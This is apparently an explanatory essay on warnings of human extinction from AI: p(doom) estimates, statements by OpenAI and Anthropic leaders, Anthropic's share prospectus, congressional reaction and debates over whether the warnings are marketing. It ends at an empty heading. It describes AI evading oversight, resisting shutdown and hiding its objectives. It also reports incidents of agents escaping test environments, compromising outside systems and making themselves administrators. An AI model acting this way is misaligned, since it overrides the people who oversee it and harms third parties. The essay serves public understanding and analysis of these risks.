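# How Experts and the Public Receive Warnings of Human Extinction from AI, and How Company Rhetoric Affects Them

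## What the warnings say and what it means to take them seriously

Researchers have publicly warned that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems, far more capable than present ones, might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have joined in these warnings, while promising large economic and medical gains from the technology they sell. By September 2026 the subject had reached the US Congress. It is hard to establish whether people take the warnings seriously, because the warnings differ in what they predict and a person can take a risk seriously in at least four ways.

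Most accounts describe two routes to extinction. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) gives them as people weaponizing extremely powerful AI and people losing control of it. In the misuse case, a hostile group or state uses AI for expertise it lacks, for instance to design and produce a pathogen. In the loss-of-control case, developers train a system whose goals turn out to differ from theirs. The system becomes able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down, and it then does something lethal, such as crippling infrastructure or making a weapon, in pursuit of a goal nobody chose. Many versions add recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build stronger AI faster than people can examine the results. This leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. *The AI Risk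 Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, also describes a slower process in which no single system misbehaves, but companies and governments hand over one decision after another until people are no longer in control. That process threatens human control more directly than human survival.

The extinction scenarios concern systems more capable than those in use when the warnings spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published that February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The experts disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios are, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. By September, Axios was citing the report's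 judgment alongside recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The evidence on misuse is more immediate. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, though a weapon a novice can make is still far from one that could kill everyone.

### Extinction risk, existential risk and p(doom)

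Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies as a result of AI. Existential risk includes extinction and also the permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Grey and Segerie distinguish both from catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza did. A disaster could therefore harm billions of people without being existential, if civilization recovered. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if it killed no one.

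The third term, p(doom), is the least precise. It means a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and people often give one without saying which catastrophe they mean or by when. There is no standard method for making the estimate. Grey and Segerie collected estimates ranging from 0%, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI, gives an estimate of 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess."

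A figure such as 10% can refer to different outcomes and time periods. Axios has described the estimate of 10% to 25% given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in two ways. Its *Behind the Curtain* column of February 2024 called it the chance that AI "could destroy humanity," while its explainer of September 2026 called it the chance of "a catastrophic outcome," which might leave most people alive. Neither article attached a date to the estimate. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several things such a figure can mean: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of either artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) or superintelligence.

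The differences are large enough to calculate. Suppose 10% means extinction within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 1% a year, and if the yearly risk never fell, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 65%. If the 10% already covers the whole century, the yearly risk is about a tenth of one percent. Now suppose the speaker means 10% on the condition that someone builds superintelligence, and thinks the odds of that are even. The chance of extinction by this route is then

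P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction, given superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

Widening the outcome an estimate covers matters as much as changing its date. Grey and Segerie list the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave a 20% chance that more than half of humans would die in the same ten years. Extinction is a narrower outcome than that, so quoting the 46% as a chance of extinction at least doubles the number he would have given.

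So two people can give the same p(doom) and expect different futures. King's essay *Taboo p(doom)*, on the forum LessWrong, describes one person who expects AI to kill everyone and another who expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and people may live very well. A comment under the essay gives a hypothetical example of the opposite confusion. Alice reports 90% because she thinks people will probably lose control. Bob is even more confident that they will, but he thinks it is worth it and counts only deaths as doom, so he reports 5%. Alice concludes that Bob expects people to stay in charge. King suggests dropping the term and describing the event instead. That seems right for any comparison between people, and it applies equally to survey questions.

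### From the statement of 2023 to the Congress of 2026

The worry is older than the current industry. In January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter asking for research into how to keep AI safe and controllable. In March 2023, another letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Extinction made headlines on May 30 of that year, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as nuclear war and pandemics.

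The statement's signatories drew as much attention as its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the heads of three leading companies at the top of its list: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also signed. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, along with executives from Microsoft and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* counted over 350 signatories.

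The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism and proposes no particular policy, so people with very different expectations could sign it. Grey and Segerie's later list of estimates puts Bengio at 20% and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80%. The signatories shared a view about how much priority the risk deserves. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might "open up discussion" and let signatories see how many others agreed. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window," the range of opinions that a public treats as respectable. Hendrycks called the event a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Critics replied the same day. Dylan Baker,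 an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was self-serving hype that distracted people from harms AI was already doing.

Warnings of human extinction from AI gained respectability slowly. In February 2024 the Axios column said that most people ignored or dismissed the idea that AI's creators thought it could wipe out the species, "because it seems too ludicrous to be true." This was two journalists' impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with how industry leaders discussed the topic freely while politicians mostly did not.

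*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, was pushing a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. But with four session days left before the November elections, House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centers and gave no sign of a broader push to regulate AI.

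The warnings had also spread beyond Washington and the technology press. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN article (Shammas, 2026), begins with Molly Kinder, a mother who read them on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school and stopped abruptly a block away. Her case is evidence that the warnings reach people outside those circles, but not of how many people they trouble.

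### Four senses of taking the risk seriously

A person may think extinction from AI is *possible*, which only requires giving it a probability above zero. Many skeptics accept this. Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI research and a prominent critic of the warnings, told interviewers that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios. He considers the risk very low but does not rule it out.

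Thinking extinction *likely* is a stronger commitment, though the threshold for "likely" depends on who is speaking. In ordinary English, an event is likely when its chance exceeds one half. People who study disasters consider a 10% chance of everybody dying appallingly high. The same respondent can therefore truthfully tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely and still hold a view that would place them among the alarmed in a survey of researchers.

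*Ranking* the risk above other issues is a matter of salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Salience depends on more than probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might rank it first because of the stakes, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million deaths in expectation, while someone who puts it at 20% might still vote on the cost of rent. The 2023 statement is about ranking, although it places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them.

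Finally, people can *act* on the belief by giving something up because of it. According to Solender, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, gave up his equity in the company, which is harder to fake than signing a statement. By contrast, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) noted in *The Economics of p(doom)* that Altman, Amodei and Musk had mentioned estimates of roughly 10% to 25% and nevertheless stayed "firmly on the path of unabated AI development." That is a fair description of 2025, but it does not prove disbelief, since an executive who expects rivals to build the technology anyway may think that stopping alone would change little.

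Growiec and Prettner also ask how much a planner acting for society would pay to reduce p(doom) to zero, which quantifies this last sense of seriousness. Few people ever face that question in a way that requires them to give anything up.

People who take the warnings seriously in one sense often don't in another, so neither can be reliably inferred from the other. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of those who make them. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would spare their staff the work of learning about the subject. Their support for the committee could easily be mistaken for agreement with Coxon.

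### What each kind of evidence can show

Company documents show what firms told the public, governments and investors, and when, but not what executives privately believe. Published arguments about motive can show whether an explanation fits a company's conduct, but they rarely settle whether its executives are sincere or self-interested, because executives of either kind may say and do the same things.

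Surveys of researchers show what probabilities informed people will state and how much they disagree, but cannot show that those probabilities are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the field lacks resolved forecasts (predictions whose outcomes are known), which are needed to check forecasters' records. It also reports that changing the framing while keeping the definition the same can shift expected arrival dates for advanced AI by 10 to 15 years.

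Opinion polls estimate how many people in a population would give a particular answer, and people's answers depend on the type of question. Concern questions measure how worried people are about an outcome, and likelihood questions measure how probable they think it is. Neither type shows whether people had thought about the outcome before being asked. Unprompted questions, which let people name threats themselves, better measure which threats are already on their minds, but miss people who worry about a threat only when reminded of it.

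Survey experiments show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, so they can establish that a message caused a change. They usually cannot show whether the change lasts more than a week or persists when people hear opposing messages. In September 2026, by contrast, a real warning reached a vast audience and politicians had to respond. But these events took place in the middle of an election campaign and had no comparison group, so nobody can observe what would have happened that autumn without the resignation.

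## What AI companies say about extinction and economic benefit

In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that people would build great companies with it in the meantime. This sounded like a joke, but a few months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had asked governments to regulate it. He co-founded OpenAI that December. At the conference he gave no reason to accept the risk for the sake of the benefit, but AI executives have been offering reasons since then.

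### Essays and proposals, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published an early version of the full argument in May 2023, about a week before the one-sentence statement on extinction. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever accepted that the technology might pose an existential risk. They argued for building it anyway because it would help solve the world's problems and bring "astonishing" economic growth, and because trying to stop it would be difficult and dangerous. They thought governments would eventually need an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

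By November 2025, OpenAI was asking governments to treat current AI and superintelligence differently. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at around the present level should spread everywhere with "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and without a separate set of rules in each of the 50 states. The company called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic," according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Rediff (2025) quotes the company as expecting better ways to live a fulfilling life, after an economic transition that "may be very difficult in some ways." Because the gravest warning applies to a future system, OpenAI could issue it and ask for light regulation of its current products without contradiction. This approach depends on someone noticing when a system has become superintelligent.

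Dario Amodei has written one essay on AI's benefits and another on its risks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned of AI systems that turn on their makers, terrorists with new weapons, dictators with new means of control, and mass unemployment. He called the passage through these risks "both turbulent and inevitable" and said the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He asked governments to control chip exports to China and to require companies by law to disclose their safety practices. He also asked writers on the subject to avoid "doomerism," by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks.

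Amodei's best-known estimate is not part of the argument in either of the title essays. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly," which could include extinction but also many other outcomes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) repeats Axios's stronger interpretation from 2024, that Amodei sees a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity.

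The number is also hard to square with his later writing unless it includes a low opinion of other people's choices. In November 2026 he rejected the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small." Suppose "very small" means 1%, and that the wrong choices lead to disaster half the time. If *q* is the chance that people choose well, an overall risk of 25% requires

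0.25 = 0.01*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*),

which makes *q* about 51%. Even if the wrong choices always led to disaster, *q* could be no higher than about 76%. Someone who holds both views therefore expects companies and governments to get it wrong at least a quarter of the time, or close to it. The two statements are more than a year apart, and he may have changed his mind in between.

In the first half of 2026, companies at most shifted their emphasis from extinction to jobs and cybersecurity, and the shift was clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In April OpenAI published policy ideas for an economy with superintelligence, which Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports under a headline about a "New Deal." Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the company's next phase in a note about tools that people would want to use and benefits for everyone;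 TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from the note. But OpenAI had been writing about a hard economic transition since at least November 2025, and Amodei's long essay on danger appeared in January. Cybersecurity also soon stopped being the milder topic, because one hacking incident involved a small loss of control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models.

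### The turn to pacing

By then, employees had publicly asked for restraint. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter on pacing AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) counts the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. Within a few months, their employers asked for restraint too. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer," Axios reported.

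Days later, after a resignation from Anthropic had put extinction on front pages, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months. CNN's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," though he added that progress would still seem fast. Eight months earlier, he had considered a substantial slowdown untenable. The danger he described had also become more specific and closer in time, though AI agents seizing the internet would be far less severe than human extinction.

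On November 30 both companies published again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, begins with medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, as his essays generally do, then turns to the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. He argues for building anyway because many actors can build powerful AI, so how they do it matters as much as whether they do. He then asks for legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies with employee-like access, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. The law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

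The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

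In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman list scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security among the benefits of AI, and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." The risk they describe is that humans lose control over the future, which could happen without any deaths. They give the same reason for building AI and for setting limits on it, which is that AI should give people more power over their lives. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

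Amodei expects careful engineering and good government to make the risk very small, but Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They therefore want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

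Pachocki had suggested a yardstick for this the week before, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word fragments,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th piece before seeing it. A model that gave each piece a probability of one quarter would score 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options every time, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ." Yet the company also says that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity does not measure that. Nor, as Constantin points out, did Altman and Brockman say where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies, or what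 would happen to one that broke the rules.

### The risk factors in Anthropic's share prospectus

On October 26, 2026, between Amodei's two essays on pacing, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. The company warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misused it, weaponized it or gave it great autonomy. Nolan's headline referred to human extinction, although existential risk is a broader term.

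Anthropic told investors that models might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." It said that its own models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successors. It added that models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. Nolan reports that the company also warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one of these cases the model found a password, made itself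 an administrator and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Mills puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Length alone is a poor measure of how alarmed a company is, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and much of Anthropic's list concerns computing power, regulators and a few large customers.

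All this is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. US securities rules require a company selling shares to disclose the material risks of the investment, and investors can sue over a material omission. Adding a warning carries little legal risk by comparison. Even if Anthropic's executives privately thought extinction impossible, its lawyers might still have advised including the sentence, given what its chief executive had been saying in public for years and what staff had said too. The State of AI had remarked before the filing that if Anthropic played the danger down, a current safety researcher would be on record contradicting it.

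Legal form also shapes what such a warning can express. A risk factor is meant to warn people that they might lose money, and The State of AI observed that the law assumes the worst outcome is a financial one. In September, before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would word the risk and tried a draft of its own. Anthropic's filing named the existential risk but mostly followed the usual formula, saying that if AI research outran the company's ability to evaluate new models, this could adversely affect its business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks the danger is severe, complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible.

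Anthropic's founders write in their letter to shareholders that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself," and that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Third-quarter revenue, reported separately, was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, growth that Mowshowitz considered a slowdown. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Mills gives $750 billion. Commitments that large make sense only if demand for AI keeps rising steeply. Ortutay notes that AI's enormous risk is part of the company's appeal to business customers, whom it courts by stressing its concern for safety.

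Recursive self-improvement features in both the growth story and the warnings. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making it the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a law to prevent recursive self-improvement in its full form. A company can consistently plan to do something it would like the law to limit for everyone, as a trawler owner can favor fishing quotas. But an investor who read only the filing and a legislator who read only the essay would form different ideas of where the company was heading.

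### Careful builders should lead

Three justifications for building AI recur in these texts, and the first is Anthropic's. Anthropic argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one careful company could not prevent it by abstaining. How much danger there is depends on how the builders behave. A careful company at the frontier can develop and publish safety methods. Its good practices also attract staff and customers, so competitors who want the same people copy those practices. If the copying goes far enough, the whole industry becomes safer than it would have been without that company. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top."

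Anthropic's chief executive says that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of them drawn by some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become "much more interested." This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits.

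However, a company at the frontier also pushes the frontier forward. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads its competitors to race toward both safer practices and superintelligence. If the best available practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, adopting better ones sooner may not make up for the lost time. He adds that a company can set a good example while in second place.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that leading "also accelerates the field," and he grants in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. His answer is Anthropic's record, which he says includes giving up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In the prospectus, Anthropic admits that its success depends on having the best models and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Whether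 the company has done more good than harm depends on what the industry would have looked like without it, which nobody can observe. The argument would fail, however, if Anthropic never gave up ground for safety, because it would then be no different from any other company. The six-week delay is modest evidence in Anthropic's favor.

### Others will build it anyway

Altman and colleagues made the second argument in 2023. They wrote that many people will want to build superintelligence because its benefits are so large, and that every year the cost of building it falls and the number of capable builders grows. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime," and even that might fail, so they concluded that "we have to get it right." Later versions of the argument also cite China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and considers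 a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies can each race or slow down, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because a company that slows down alone loses the market. Yet both would prefer that both slow down rather than both race. The argument therefore supports an enforceable agreement, since it shows that slowing down alone achieves little, not that racing is good. Altman and Brockman more or less say this when they ask for shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that it halted work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a test environment, and that the halt came "at a real competitive cost."

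Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes the strongest objection to the version about China. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. America therefore cannot slow down enough on its own without falling behind, so safety requires a deal with China. He would pause research now, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate very hard. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. On this view, the Chinese threat is a reason to seek an agreement first, and a company that treats rivalry as a fixed fact makes an agreement less likely.

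Amodei's reply is partial. His September plan included coordination with China on safety and continued controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz summarizes the second essay as saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The two men agree that America can slow down somewhat, but they disagree about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. On that question, Amodei mainly states in the essay that he believes it can be done and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

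### Delay costs lives and wealth

The third and simplest argument is that if AI will cure diseases, slowing it down means more people will die before the cures arrive. Amodei drew on his own experience to make this argument in a CBS interview in September 2026. According to *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report of the interview by 龙, his father died of hepatitis C when treatment cured about 40% of patients, and a drug that cured 95% arrived a few years later. Amodei had also had an early cancer that he thought might have killed him if he had had it in 1950. Asked about a bill that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, he said that a complete ban would forfeit the medical breakthroughs and that he could not accept this. The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument much more strongly in a 2023 manifesto, writing that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths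 AI could have prevented were "a form of murder."

Against this, delay postpones the benefits while extinction cancels them, and kills everyone who was waiting. Some rough arithmetic shows how much turns on the comparison. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

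30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%,

or a little under four tenths of a percentage point, leaving future generations out of the account. For anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, a year of delay needs to remove only about one twenty-seventh of it. For someone like Andreessen, who puts the chance at zero, no delay can be worth it. So the argument from lost lives has force mainly for people who already think the risk is tiny, or who think that waiting would do nothing to reduce it.

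Amodei's reply is, in effect, that he accepts the trade-off for a short delay and rejects it for a ban. This position is coherent, but it doesn't settle how long the delay should be. The same calculation would justify a delay of far more than six weeks if more time kept improving safety at a similar rate. Wealth is harder to include in this calculation than lives, and the companies seldom try. They tend only to describe economic growth as astonishing.

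### Executives and investors who reject the warnings

Several of the most powerful people in the industry think the warnings are wrong or harmful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, said in a podcast interview in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" borrowed from science fiction. He argued that investment makes AI safer and more useful, and that pessimism frightens people away from investing. In June 2025 he had said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that safe development should happen in the open. Huang shares the companies' assumption that developers make AI safe by building it, but he draws the opposite conclusion about what they should tell the public.

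Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company around the end of 2025, objects on technical grounds. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." In his view, language models lack real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so superintelligence will need a different design that nobody has built yet. He argues that engineers can give that design its goals and limits, much as they made jet engines reliable while developing them. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. His argument is weakest in assuming that engineers will be able to specify goals reliably in something smarter than they are, a problem Pachocki says no lab has solved. His claims about the limits of language models have also become harder to defend as AI agents have carried out long tasks, and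 sometimes break-ins, on their own.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mostly avoids the subject of extinction. In a July 2025 letter, he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own aims. He mentioned "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would be careful about what it released openly, but the bad future he described was one in which AI replaces much of society's work. Microsoft took a middle position. Outlook Business reported that in November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people, with safety measures developed alongside it. Andreessen rejects the idea of extinction more firmly than any of them. He argued in 2023 that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control, and that it is a category error to suppose it might decide to kill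 us.

Even the companies that issue warnings want different things from governments. OpenAI argued in 2025 against a patchwork of state laws, while Amodei wants states to remain free to go beyond federal law. Fortune reported that in April 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's policy suggestions, including audits and incident reporting, but pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in a political fund that lobbies for rules the industry likes. By the autumn OpenAI was asking, in its *AI policy window*, for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop." Altman and Brockman don't fully agree either. Twelve days before their joint proposal, Altman told *The New York Times* that both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but that they differed over the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People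 Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

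## Are the warnings marketing? The arguments over motive

Critics of the companies' warnings make several different accusations, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others. Some say that fear sells the product. Others say that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from harms AI already causes, or that it leads to rules only large companies can afford to follow. Some also object on moral grounds that nobody should announce a deadly risk and then go on creating it, which applies even to executives who believe their own warnings.

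### Fear as a sales pitch

The fear-marketing claim is that companies talk of extinction because it makes their products look powerful and raises their value. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a version of this claim to the BBC in the spring of 2026, when she called the companies' alarms "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power." Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats the remark. On this view, companies are claiming that their technology can do extraordinary things whether they warn about it or boast about it, and they have not backed up the claim in either case.

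Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, had already suggested how a frightening message might lead to sales. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote in Undark after the 2023 extinction statement. In his account, buyers act on a smaller, more immediate fear that competitors who adopt such a powerful tool will leave them behind. Governments may likewise fear falling behind China.

Investors may be a more important audience for the warnings than buyers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, made a similar point in a discussion before Anthropic's share sale, reported in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).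 She suggested that investors, who would normally value a company less for so grave a risk, may now see danger as a sign of a technical lead. Her colleague Sean O'Kane objected that the recent break-ins by AI agents did not look like polished publicity. He thought they suggested that the companies had not fully understood what their models were doing.

Most of these critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not." Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls them "criti-hype," the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Yet he doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, or of Evan Hubinger, who stayed and supported him. Calo thought that most signatories of the 2023 statement were genuinely worried. The strong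 form of the critics' claim is that executives warn of extinction because it pays and would otherwise keep quiet, and proof of their sincerity would count against it. The weak form is that the warnings help business whatever the reasons for them, which could be true even if everyone giving them is sincere.

Defenders of the warnings usually argue that the fear is older than the companies. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself," but people were telling it before most of that industry existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was in the field before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told Canada's parliament that the claim of a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, according to the record at openparliament.ca. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page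 record of an October 2013 debate between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology then, and OpenAI was founded two years later. The companies cannot have invented the worry, but they have given it a much larger audience and could still use it to sell their products.

Another reply is that people with no shares to sell are worried too. Alexander cites Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He concludes that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those in the companies. But he gives no separate figure for people inside the companies, so the survey supports only the conclusion that the worry is common outside them. Academics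 can also gain from alarm when it brings donations to their laboratories, as Calo noted, though they have no product whose price a warning might raise.

### Distant risks and present harms

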